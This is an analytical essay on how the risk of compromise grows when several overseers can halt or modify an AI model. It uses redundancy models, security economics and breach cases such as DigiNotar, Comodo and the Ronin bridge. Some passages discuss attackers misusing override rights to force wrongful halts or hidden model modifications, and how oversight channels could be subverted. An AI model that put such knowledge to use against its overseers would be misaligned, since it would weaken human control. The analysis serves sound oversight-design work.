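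The size of these effects is unclear. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined an example of Sagan's in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the larger force became far better than a single guard. With a 5% reduction, the force soon became almost perfect as guards were added. No public data could show which assumption was right.

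Bunn accepted that more guards mean a greater chance of hiring a traitor, but pointed out that a larger force can also have two people present for every critical task. He was more worried about rapid hiring. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that the rush to add guards at American nuclear plants after 2001 had led to overtired guards and weaker vetting. An agency that had to staff a round-the-clock halt desk within a few months might have the same problems.

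### When overseers share a weakness

Compromises of different overseers are unlikely to be fully independent. If two agencies use the same remote-support software, someone who steals the supplier's key might get into both. A weakness that exposes several overseers at once is called a *common cause*.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with common causes of failure for decades, because a plant's backup pumps are of little use if they all break for the same reason. In its handbook, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes several ways to calculate this risk. The simplest, the *beta-factor model*, splits each component's chance of failure into a part from causes that affect it alone and a part from causes it shares with the rest of its group. In this model, a shared cause makes every component in the group fail.

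Suppose half of each overseer's 2% yearly risk of compromise comes from one shared weakness. Each of the ten overseers then has a 1% chance of being compromised on its own, and the shared weakness has a 1% chance of exposing them all. The group therefore faces eleven separate 1% risks. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10.5%, compared with 18.3% if the overseers' risks were fully independent.

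| Event within a year, for ten overseers | Independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one compromise | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Two or more | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Three or more | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| All ten | Practically zero | 1.0% |
| Average number of compromises | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A shared weakness lowers the total risk because it concentrates the compromises in fewer years. The average number per year is the same in both columns, but more years have none. The chance that any two particular overseers are compromised in the same year also rises, from 0.04% to about 1%. If a halt required any two of the ten overseers to agree, the relevant row would be "two or more" and the formula would have to change.

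In this calculation, sharing a supplier leaves each overseer's risk at 2% and changes only where that risk comes from. If ten agencies, each with a 2% risk, all installed a new product that added a 1% chance of exposing them together, the total risk would rise from 18.3% to 19.1%.

Designers of backup systems usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) criticises programme managers who believe that a second component halves the chance of failure. That holds only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do. A system with backups fails only when all of them fail, so assuming independence makes it look safer than it is. When several overseers hold override rights, an attacker needs to compromise only one, so the same assumption can make ten overseers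 look more dangerous than they are.

Whether or not compromises are independent, the chance that at least one overseer is compromised can't be lower than the largest individual chance or higher than the sum of the individual chances. For ten overseers, each with a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, it must lie between 2%, if they are always compromised together, and 20%, if no two are ever compromised in the same year.

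It is also hard to know which overseers belong in one group. The NRC's handbook says components can be linked by their service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. It warns that components from different manufacturers can still share a design. In 1998 two kinds of pump at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, one with an electric motor and one with a steam turbine, failed because of the same kind of packing. Similarly, two agencies might buy their login systems from rival companies that rely on the same code.

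### When the attacker chooses the target

The arithmetic so far assumes that each overseer is compromised independently and by chance, but attackers choose their targets. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian compares three ways that several parties' efforts can combine to protect a system, and illustrates them with city walls.

- **Total effort:** everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
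- **Weakest link:** the defence is only as good as the lowest point of the wall.
- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Overseers who can each act alone resemble the weakest link, since an attacker needs only one of them. In Varian's model each party chooses the effort x that is best for itself, by maximising

v × P − c × x

where v is what the party gains if the system holds, P is the chance that it holds, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. In the weakest-link case P depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, so a party gains nothing by being more secure than the least secure member. It matches the others up to the level it would have chosen alone. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level for everyone. The group could also settle at an even lower level, but Varian thinks the highest of the possible outcomes is the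 likely one.

In a simple version, the chance of a compromise is e^−x, where x is a party's effort, so each added unit of effort lowers the chance by less than the one before. A party stops adding effort when another unit would cost as much as it saves. This happens when the chance of a compromise equals c ÷ v, where c is the cost of a unit of effort and v is the party's loss from a compromise. A developer for which v is 100 times c stops at 1%, while an agency for which v is 20 times c stops at 5%.

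If the two share the power to halt an AI model, then in Varian's model the risk is the agency's 5%, and the developer no longer has a reason to keep its own risk at 1%. Suppose the developer spends less on security and its risk also rises to 5%. If attackers then try both organisations independently, the total risk is 9.75%, compared with 6% when the developer was at 1%. In practice, the developer probably wouldn't relax that far, because it has other things to protect, such as its weights and its customers' data.

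One reason to expect agencies to have the lower ratio is that if somebody misuses an agency's right to halt a model, most of the loss falls on the developer and its customers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites work by Kunreuther and Heal on this problem, which they call *interdependent security*. When one party's poor protection raises its neighbours' risk, parties that decide for themselves spend too little on protection. However, an agency also has its reputation to lose, and a law could require it to spend more on security than it would choose to.

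*Free riding*, in which a party relies on others to do the work, is more of a danger for defences that overseers build together, such as a service that warns all of them about attacks. These defences are closer to the total-effort case in Varian's model, where the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and does less than the group needs. That party might well be the developer.

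Varian's results on group size seem to contradict the growth formula. If parties have different costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more join, because each newcomer might be worse than everyone already there. But if all the parties are identical, their number makes no difference, so ten overseers with a 2% risk each would be as safe as one. The formula gives those ten a combined risk of 18.3%.

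The results differ because the formula assumes that each overseer fails independently, so ten overseers give an attacker ten chances of a careless click. Varian's model has a single chance of failure, which depends on the least protected party, as if one attack tested everyone and got past either all of the identical parties or none of them. Real attacks include both kinds. A group that has found an unknown flaw in a common firewall may be able to get into every agency that uses it, while a group that sends fake emails needs to fool only one official.

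*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) shows that the weakest-link arrangement becomes fragile as it grows. If each party has a small chance p of abandoning protection, the chance that at least one does so follows the same 1 − (1 − p)^n formula and approaches certainty in a large group. The others know this, so they stop paying for a defence that one defector could ruin and spend their money on limiting their own losses instead. For an AI developer, that might mean preparing to restart a model quickly after a wrongful halt.

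### How many attempts an attacker gets

The total risk can match that of the easiest target or approach the sum across all targets, depending largely on how many attempts attackers make and what they know. In the earlier example, an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against the developer and a 5% chance against the agency. An attacker with one attempt has a 5% chance if he knows which is weaker and a 3% chance if he picks at random. If separate attackers try both, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%.

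Adding overseers as secure as the existing ones does not help an attacker who has a fixed number of attempts, because he could already make all of them against the first overseer. The growth formula therefore applies only if each new overseer increases the total number of attempts.

That is realistic for mass attacks. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost barely rises when the number of victims doubles, such as ordinary phishing, from those that need work on each victim. Mass attacks can reach everyone with an email address, so every new overseer adds to the total risk. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that such attackers don't face a weakest-link defence, because their attacks must be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs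 would cost far more than it earned.

Criminals also struggle to find victims who are worth the work. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes an attacker who can profit from only one person in 10,000 but needs one attack in 20 to succeed. He would have to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. This difficulty protects most internet users, but it would not protect overseers, because a law that gives an agency the power to halt a model also identifies that agency to attackers. A foreign intelligence service also doesn't need to make a profit, so for such an attacker the easiest target is a better guide to the risk than the sum.

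A determined attacker may pass over the easiest target for a more valuable one. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models attackers as choosing the target with the best combination of vulnerability and value. He argues, without a formal proof, that defenders then spend too much on their own protection and too little on shared warnings. A defender who improves his own security may only divert the attacker to someone else, but a shared warning helps everybody.

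Redirecting an attacker helps even less than usual when the parties oversee the same model. Grossklags and colleagues describe a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected party. This game fits a thief who wants any computer he can get. If an attacker wants to halt a model, an agency that diverts him to another agency keeps its own systems safe, but the model still stops.

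Bono also gives a reason why p might rise with the number of overseers. In his model the chance of a breach at one entry point, before attackers start using AI, is

q₀ ÷ (q₀ + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

where q₀ is the chance with no additional defence and D is the strength of the defence there. Take q₀ as 10% and D as 9, and the chance is 1.1%. If the defender has to spread the same effort over ten entry points, so that D falls to 0.9 at each, the chance at each becomes 5.5%. Bono finds that if warnings from one entry point fully inform the defence of the others, their number stops mattering.

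A new agency usually brings its own security budget, so this dilution would mostly affect the developer, whose security team would have ten sets of accounts and order channels to watch instead of one. The team shouldn't check them in a predictable rotation. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys games in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests, and an opponent who can predict a fixed division can exploit it. Bono notes that shared warnings can help defenders spot what attackers do after breaking into a common supplier, but cannot prevent the original break-in.

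### Chance multiplied by damage

The growth formula gives every compromise equal weight, although a wrongful halt and a hidden modification can differ greatly in the harm they do. We can account for this by multiplying each overseer's chance of a compromise by the damage that would follow, then adding up the results. Grossklags and colleagues calculate each party's expected loss in a similar way, from the chance of an attack, the size of the loss, and how far protection and insurance reduce them.

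Suppose a wrongful halt costs $10 million and a hidden modification costs $500 million, because the model gives users dangerous help for weeks before anyone notices. The developer can both halt and modify the model, and an attacker who gained its power would choose to modify. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected loss is $5 million a year.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise | Expected loss per year |
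|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 1% | $5 million |
| Plus an agency at 5% that can only halt | About 6% | $5.5 million |
| Plus an agency at 5% that can also modify | About 6% | $30 million |

The chance of a compromise, shown in the middle column, is the same for both agencies. But the agency that can only halt the model raises the expected loss by a tenth, while the one that can also modify the model multiplies the expected loss by six. The loss figures assume that a modification does fifty times as much harm as a halt. If the model helped to run a hospital or a power grid, an unexpected halt could do more harm than a modification.

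Adding the risks together works best when each compromise does separate damage. The sum is too high if attackers use two stolen rights to halt the same model at the same time, because the model goes down only once. The sum may be too low if a shared weakness lets attackers halt several developers' models together, because customers of one developer can't switch to another.

### Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses

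The laws and bills name most of the organisations with an override right, so their number is the easiest input to find. The number of people who could reach the controls is rarely public.

The 2% is a guess. The nearest measurement is the British government survey's 3% yearly rate of unauthorised access at large businesses. The 0.1% per person is also a guess, because the hospital's phishing experiment measured clicks, not stolen rights. The total depends heavily on the chance assumed for each overseer. For ten independent overseers, it is 4.9% a year if each has a 0.5% chance and 40.1% if each has a 5% chance.

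Even less evidence supports the figure for the shared half of the risk. The NRC can estimate such shares for pumps and diesel generators because analysts can count, in records of past failures, how many events disabled one component, how many disabled two, and so on. There is no comparable record for organisations that can halt AI models, and the damage figures are also invented.

Experiments could fill some of these gaps. Bunn recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into American nuclear sites. An overseer could hire testers to phone its helpdesk, send its officers fake emails and try to reach the console. These tests would show how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many real attackers will try.

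## What happened in systems with many keyholders

No AI overseer has a long enough record to show how often attacks on overseers succeed. Two older, non-AI systems do have a record of thefts. In both, many parties held *signing keys*, the secret keys used to create digital signatures. One system protects websites, and the other moved cryptocurrency.

### How a browser checks a website

When someone visits her bank's website, her browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The website sends a *certificate*, a file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. A *certificate authority* signs the certificate after checking that whoever requested it controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they accept, called a *root store*, and those authorities can approve others. If the signature traces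 back to an authority on the list, the browser connects without a warning.

With few exceptions, any of these authorities could sign for any domain, so in terms of the growth formula, each could act alone. A bank could choose where to buy its certificate, but it couldn't stop hundreds of other organisations from signing one in its name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in its *SSL Observatory* that encrypted web traffic was only as secure as the least competent authority.

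It was hard to find out how many certificate authorities there were. For *An Observatory for the SSLiverse* (2010), Eckersley and Burns scanned the internet for servers that offered encrypted connections and collected about 1.3 million distinct valid certificates. They found 651 organisation names on the certificates of authorities that Windows or Firefox would accept, including the US Department of Homeland Security, Ford and Marks and Spencer.

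Critics in the mailing-list discussion *The EFF 650 CAs lie* objected that most of these organisations were only customers of a real authority, which issued certificates under their names but kept the signing keys itself. An employee of the authority Sectigo estimated in 2020 that about 170 bodies controlled a signing key. Eckersley (2011), in *Number of CAs*, had already replied to such complaints that any plausible count would be too high for website operators facing determined attackers.

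| What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations behind Mozilla's root store, 2010 | About 60 |
| Bodies that control a signing key, 2020 estimate | About 170 |
| Organisation names on authorities' certificates, 2010 | 651 |
| Certificates that allow their holder to sign others, 2010 | 1,482 |

Anyone who put these figures into the growth formula would get very different answers.

### A partner's account at Comodo

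Comodo, a large certificate authority, let partner companies check applicants and order certificates through accounts on its system. On 15 March 2011 an attacker got into one user's account at one partner. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), he created a new username and password and ordered nine certificates for login pages and other addresses belonging to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, Skype and Mozilla.

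Comodo found the nine certificates almost immediately through an internal check and revoked them. It knows that the attacker received one of them, and it detected no use of any after revocation, so there are no known victims. Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, because the attack came mainly from Iranian addresses and the attacker wanted to impersonate communication services rather than banks. This evidence is circumstantial, and Comodo had a reason to describe the intruder as formidable, since its partner had just been broken into.

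Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticised how much Comodo trusted partners whose network security it did not oversee. No count of authorities included these partners, even though one stolen login at a partner was enough to obtain a certificate for Google.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, blocked the nine certificates individually because telling users to stop trusting Comodo altogether would have risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. It also kept quiet for several days until the fix was ready, fearing that the attackers would block Firefox's security updates if they knew. Mozilla later called its silence the wrong decision.

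On 26 March somebody tried to misuse another reseller's account and failed. Comodo credited its new controls and believed it was the same attacker.

### One password at DigiNotar

The next victim was DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed the break-in.

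1. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers.
2. From there he reached the office network and then, on 1 July, the separate network that held the signing servers.
3. On 10 July he issued his first rogue certificate.
4. On 19 July DigiNotar discovered the breach. It revoked the rogue certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion.
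5. It had missed a certificate that covered Google's services. In August somebody used it to intercept traffic meant for Google from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The number of addresses is only a very rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs.

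DigiNotar's defences were poor. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), found outdated software on the web servers and no antivirus program on any machine Fox-IT examined. The signing servers were in a heavily protected room but could be reached over the network, and a single username and weak password gave access to all of them. An independent auditor had nevertheless checked DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

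At least thirty authorities ran on those servers, some in the names of Delft University of Technology, the Dutch Bar Association and Renault-Nissan's Dutch business. The shared password exposed them all, even though they looked like separate keyholders. Prins found evidence that the intruder had misused six. The intruder probably could not misuse one that served card payments, because its key worked only after somebody activated it with a smartcard, and DigiNotar said the card had stayed in a vault throughout.

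Fox-IT also found that a phrase left on one of DigiNotar's signing servers had appeared in the Comodo attack. If the same person or group carried out both attacks, an attacker whom Comodo had shut out in March was inside DigiNotar by June. Having many keyholders increases the risk from a persistent attacker, who can try another after being shut out of one.

DigiNotar went bankrupt. Investigators could no longer tell its genuine certificates from forgeries, so even customers with genuine ones had to replace them. A developer that learned of an intruder at an agency might have to re-examine every recent order from that agency, including the real ones.

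### Measuring power that nobody used

DigiNotar had little need for the power to sign for Google. *CAge* (Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) examined how common such unused power was. An internet-wide scan found 1,207 authorities that could sign for any domain. Of these, 787 had never signed for a .com address, and about two-thirds had signed in at most one top-level domain (the last part of an address, such as .com or .uk). More than 200 German universities and research institutes controlled authorities, each technically able to sign a certificate for a foreign government.

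The team proposed that browsers learn where each authority normally signs and warn the user when a certificate falls outside that range. To measure the benefit, they counted the existing sites that a thief with each authority's key could impersonate, and defined the attack surface as the sum of those counts.

If ten authorities can each sign for all 1,000 sites, the attack surface is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. If eight of them can sign only within a national domain that has 100 sites, the attack surface falls to (2 × 1,000) + (8 × 100) = 2,800, a reduction of 72%.

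On the real data, limiting each authority to top-level domains where it had already signed certificates cut the attack surface by 75%. Requiring it to have signed for more than 25 sites in a top-level domain cut the attack surface by 89%. The basic rule would have caused little disruption, because 99.84% of new certificates in a second scan six months later complied with it.

These figures measure how much a thief could do with a key, not his chance of getting one, which would stay the same because there would still be 1,207 authorities to attack. The sum also treats every authority as equally easy to break into and every site as equally valuable.

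Kasten and colleagues checked their rule against the two 2011 attacks. It would have caught the false Google certificate, because a survey a year earlier had found no .com certificates signed by the DigiNotar authority that issued it. It would have missed the Comodo certificates, because the authority that issued them had already signed more than 25,000 certificates for .com sites. The rule therefore helps least with the busiest keyholders, whose work requires broad rights. An AI developer also needs broad rights, because it has to be able to change its own model.

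The result carries over to overseers, but the method of setting the limits does not. An agency might go years without using an emergency power to halt a model, and a rule based on past use would take that power away, so lawmakers would have to decide the scope of the agency's powers in advance.

### Public logs and the removal of authorities

DigiNotar's rogue certificates stayed hidden partly because nobody outside the company could see what it had signed. After the attack, engineers developed *Certificate Transparency*, a set of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that many browsers now refuse a certificate without proof that at least two logs contain it. The logs don't stop a thief from issuing a certificate, but a site's owner can search them for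 certificates she didn't request.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had to write about the system because it had failed to use the system properly. Its service at 1.1.1.1 translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina blamed a mistake during internal testing and said it had destroyed the matching keys, a claim Cloudflare could not verify.

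The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not respond until September 2025, after outsiders had noticed them. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) reported them to a public mailing list in *Incident Report*, when three were still valid. Cloudflare's own monitoring had not sent alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and its staff had mishandled two private reports in the preceding days. Cloudflare's account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on a company that offers a service warning customers about this kind of certificate.

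Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a matching key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not, which limited the number of potential victims. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that use its service don't require certificates to be logged, so an attacker would have had no reason to log one.

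A public log would be more useful against a secret change to an AI model than against a halt, which users notice anyway. It would need software that rejects unlogged changes and somebody who reads the log, both of which were missing here.

Browser makers have also become more willing to remove authorities. Google requires each authority in Chrome's root store to provide users with more value than risk (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). In 2025 it applied this test to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The Stack quotes Google's complaint that they had repeatedly failed to comply and had broken promises to improve, which Google weighed against the "inherent risk" that every trusted authority poses. Chrome rejected only those of their certificates logged after 31 July 2025, to avoid the disruption that Mozilla had feared in 2011. Microsoft (2025) similarly used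 a cut-off date for a list of certificates from the authority Entrust.

Browser makers sometimes remove a key that is no longer needed. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists reducing "unnecessary trust surface" among its reasons for retiring certificates.

AI developers could not do the same with their overseers. Google can drop a certificate authority whose security it dislikes, but if the law lets an agency halt a model, the developer has to accept the agency's orders even if it guards its accounts badly. Only the legislature or a court could take that power away.

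### The Ronin bridge

The second system, the Ronin *bridge*, was designed so that no keyholder could act alone. It let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between the game's own network and the rest of the market. Nine computers called *validators* each held a signing key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

On 23 March 2022 attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $600 million. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, described the theft in Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022).

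1. The attackers deceived an employee of Sky Mavis with a targeted message and used his or her access to get into the company's systems.
2. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the attackers now had four signatures and needed one more.
3. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game, ran another validator. In November 2021 it had agreed to let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf, because the company was struggling to serve a surge of players.
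4. That arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers used it three months later to obtain the fifth signature.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for detecting large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, after a user tried and failed to withdraw money, according to another report in Fortune (2022). The FBI attributed the attack to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

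Anyone who fully compromised Sky Mavis could get the five signatures needed out of nine, so the chance of losing the bridge was the company's own chance of being compromised. If each validator independently had a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of losing five or more in the same year would be less than one in two million. If Sky Mavis had that same 2% chance, the bridge was tens of thousands of times less safe than it looked on paper.

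Sky Mavis responded by adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100. More validators help only if the number of required signatures also rises and independent organisations hold the keys. They would do little to protect against another forgotten permission.

An overseer could create the same kind of gap. Suppose an agency is short of staff over a holiday and lets another agency's night desk send halt orders in its name. If nobody cancels the arrangement afterwards, an attacker can use the second agency's accounts to send an order that the developer will accept, even though the night desk isn't on any list of overseers.

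### Numbers, weak defences and unneeded rights

If the 651 organisations in the EFF's count had each faced an independent 2% yearly chance of compromise, the growth formula's assumptions would predict about 13 compromises a year. Two were compromised in 2011, Comodo and DigiNotar, which is a rate of about 0.3%, or 1.2% if there were 170 keyholders instead of 651. These are poor estimates, because 2011 is famous for these attacks and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. The cases also can't show how quickly risk grows with the number of keyholders, since there was no otherwise identical web with only ten authorities for comparison. Having many keyholders clearly left other targets for an attacker after the Comodo compromise, but the Ronin bridge suffered an enormous loss with only nine validators.

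The weakest-keyholder explanation fits DigiNotar well, but partly because investigators searched it for flaws after the attack and nobody searched the other authorities as thoroughly. Before the attacks, Eckersley and Burns compared some authorities on one measure of diligence, whether they had revoked certificates with guessable keys. A software bug had limited these keys to at most about 131,000 possible values. Comodo had revoked 29 of its 30 affected certificates, while Equifax had revoked none of its 140. Comodo was among the most careful on this measure, but the attacker still got in through its partner.

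In both cases that did serious harm, a party held signing rights it didn't need. DigiNotar could sign certificates for Google although it had no business doing so, and Sky Mavis could still sign for the Axie DAO after the reason for that arrangement had ended. However, hundreds of certificate authorities had unused power over .com, and there is no sign that attackers abused more than a few of them. Unneeded rights therefore explain why these thefts were so damaging better than they explain where the attackers got in, which was where defences were weak or employees were deceived.

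This applies more to an overseer whose override right works like a console login than to one that sends orders the developer's staff can question, because a certificate authority's signature worked without Google's agreement. DigiNotar is also a better guide to a hidden modification of a model than to a forced halt, because whoever used the false Google certificate needed the victims not to notice.

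### The failures that nobody reported

All of these cases are known because something went wrong and somebody noticed, the same selection bias that limits Verizon's breach data. They exclude systems that ran for years without trouble, which makes shared power look more dangerous than it is, but they also exclude undiscovered thefts, which makes it look safer. The cases alone cannot show which effect is larger.

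Whether a theft becomes known depends on what the thief takes. The missing money at Ronin was noticed within a week. DigiNotar did not report its breach promptly, and the public learned of it only after an Iranian user's Chrome browser warned him about a Google certificate. Nobody challenged Fina's mistakes for a year and a half, although they were visible in public logs.

In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues looked beyond reported failures, as the British survey of businesses does. They ran an automatic checker on certificates that browsers trust and found that errors had fallen drastically since 2012. But they looked for technical mistakes in how authorities constructed certificates, and an authority that makes none can still lose its key.

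A clean record would also be weak evidence that AI overseers are secure, because there are so few of them. Suppose there are six, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that all six get through ten years without a compromise is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If the yearly risk were 5% each, that chance would still be almost 5%. A decade without a compromise would therefore not prove that each overseer's yearly risk was below 2%.

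## What an additional overseer protects against

An additional overseer could halt a dangerous model that the developer had failed to stop. It might also notice that the developer, or another overseer, had been compromised. The growth formula includes neither benefit, since it covers only the ways an attacker could misuse the overseer's right to halt or modify the model. Anyone who judged overseers by attack surface alone would therefore reject even one whose protection outweighed the added risk.

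### Missed halts and wrongful halts

Suppose each overseer has a 20% chance of failing to halt the model in an emergency, because it doesn't see the danger, doubts the evidence or can't act in time. If these failures are independent, the chance that all n overseers fail is 0.2^n. A second overseer cuts that chance from 20% to 4%, and a third cuts it to 0.8%.

Each overseer also has the illustrative 2% yearly chance of being compromised. If every compromise leads to a wrongful halt, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful halt with n overseers is 1 − 0.98^n. When a missed emergency and a wrongful halt are equally bad, we can add the two chances and find the number of overseers that gives the lowest total.

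| Overseers | All miss the emergency | At least one wrongful halt | Total if an emergency is certain that year | Total if an emergency has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 22% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.8% | 7.9% | 7.8% |

If an emergency is certain, three overseers are best. If it has a 10% chance, one is best, though two are almost as good.

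Equal costs are unrealistic, because an emergency that nobody stops could do far more harm than an outage. To allow for this, let e be the yearly chance of an emergency, and let k be the cost of missing one divided by the cost of a wrongful halt. The expected yearly cost, measured in wrongful halts, is then:

e × k × 0.2^n + (1 − 0.98^n)

A second overseer lowers this cost if e × k is above about 0.12, a third if it is above 0.6, and a fourth if it is above 2.9. Someone who expects a 1% yearly chance of an emergency a hundred times as costly as a wrongful halt gets e × k = 1 and should want three overseers. Someone who agrees on every security figure but puts the chance of that emergency at 0.1% gets 0.1 and should want only one.

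The 20% and the 2% are both guesses, and experience may not show whether either is right. On 12 June, Anthropic left two models running for hours after officials had asked it to take them down. Whether that counts as a missed halt depends on who was right about the jailbreak.

The two guesses are also linked. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes the "dedicated worker" problem, in which conscientious staff defeat security measures that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. A duty officer determined never to miss an emergency might keep her login codes next to the console. Her agency would then miss fewer halts but be easier to compromise.

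### Noticing that someone else has been compromised

An additional overseer might test a model regularly and find that it has started answering questions it used to refuse. The overseer might also see a halt order from another agency, call that agency and learn that nobody there sent it. Outsiders often notice what the victim has missed. For example, BeyondTrust warned the Treasury about the stolen key, and people outside Cloudflare spotted the unauthorised certificates for its service.

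We can roughly estimate the value of this protection using the made-up losses from the growth calculations. The developer's expected loss from hidden modifications was $5 million a year, and an agency with only a right to halt added $0.5 million. If that agency spotted hidden modifications early enough to prevent half the damage, it would save $2.5 million a year. Preventing a tenth of the damage would be enough to offset the risk it adds.

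An outside evaluator that can't halt or modify a model could run the same tests as an overseer that can, and warn the developer. The right to halt adds protection only when a warning isn't enough, for instance because the engineer who receives it has taken a bribe, or because an intruder has locked the developer out of its own systems. An agency that can only halt models also can't restart one that another agency has wrongly stopped. It can help expose the forgery that led to the halt, but the developer has to restart the model.

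### Why a second right to modify is worth less

Once any overseer has halted a dangerous model, the repair can usually wait for the developer, which knows how it trained the model. A second party that can modify the model is useful mainly when the developer won't repair it or when halting it would be dangerous, for example because a hospital depends on it. In the hospital's case, disabling one capability might be much safer than halting the whole model.

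Halts also combine more easily than modifications. If two agencies halt the same model, the result is the same as if only one had, but if they each change the model's safeguards, one change may undo the other, and someone has to work out which version is running.

The case for a second holder is weaker still for the right to modify, because in the same made-up figures a wrongful modification costs fifty times as much as a wrongful halt. An emergency that gave e × k = 1 for the right to halt would give only 0.02 for the right to modify, well below the 0.12 that justifies a second holder. Detection can't make up the difference, because an agency with a 5% chance of being compromised would add $25 million a year in expected losses if it could modify the model, and even perfect detection of the developer's compromises could save only $5 million.

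### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

The two-sided calculation assumes that the first overseer stays as careful after a second one joins. Scott Sagan questioned this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that extra guards at nuclear sites could backfire through common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation. A Farnam Street blog post, *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, reprints long extracts in which he explains each danger with cases from outside the nuclear industry.

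**Common-mode errors.** An additional engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, an unrealistically high figure chosen for illustration. A plane with one engine then has a 10% chance of crashing. With two engines, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one fails destructively and a 0.4% chance that both merely stop, leaving the plane without power, for a total of 8.2%. With three engines, the total rises to 11.5%, higher than with one. Sagan notes that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

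A traitor among guards is like the engine fire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how officials failed to remove Sikh bodyguards from Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security unit after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of them killed her that October.

A backup can also fail together with the thing it is meant to check. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Forden, 2009), a blog post, retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, headquarters could ask the crew whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or communications had broken down. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both and might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun. An agency that treated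 a break in a developer's data feed as a sign of an emergency could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

**Social shirking** can weaken redundancy among people, who may leave work to colleagues they know are also doing it. Backup pumps can't do this. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a published reply to Sagan, describes two pilots who were meant to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

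*With safety and security, more can be less* gives a larger example. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure. It may have, but we can't tell from the crash whether ten reviewers would have caught the error.

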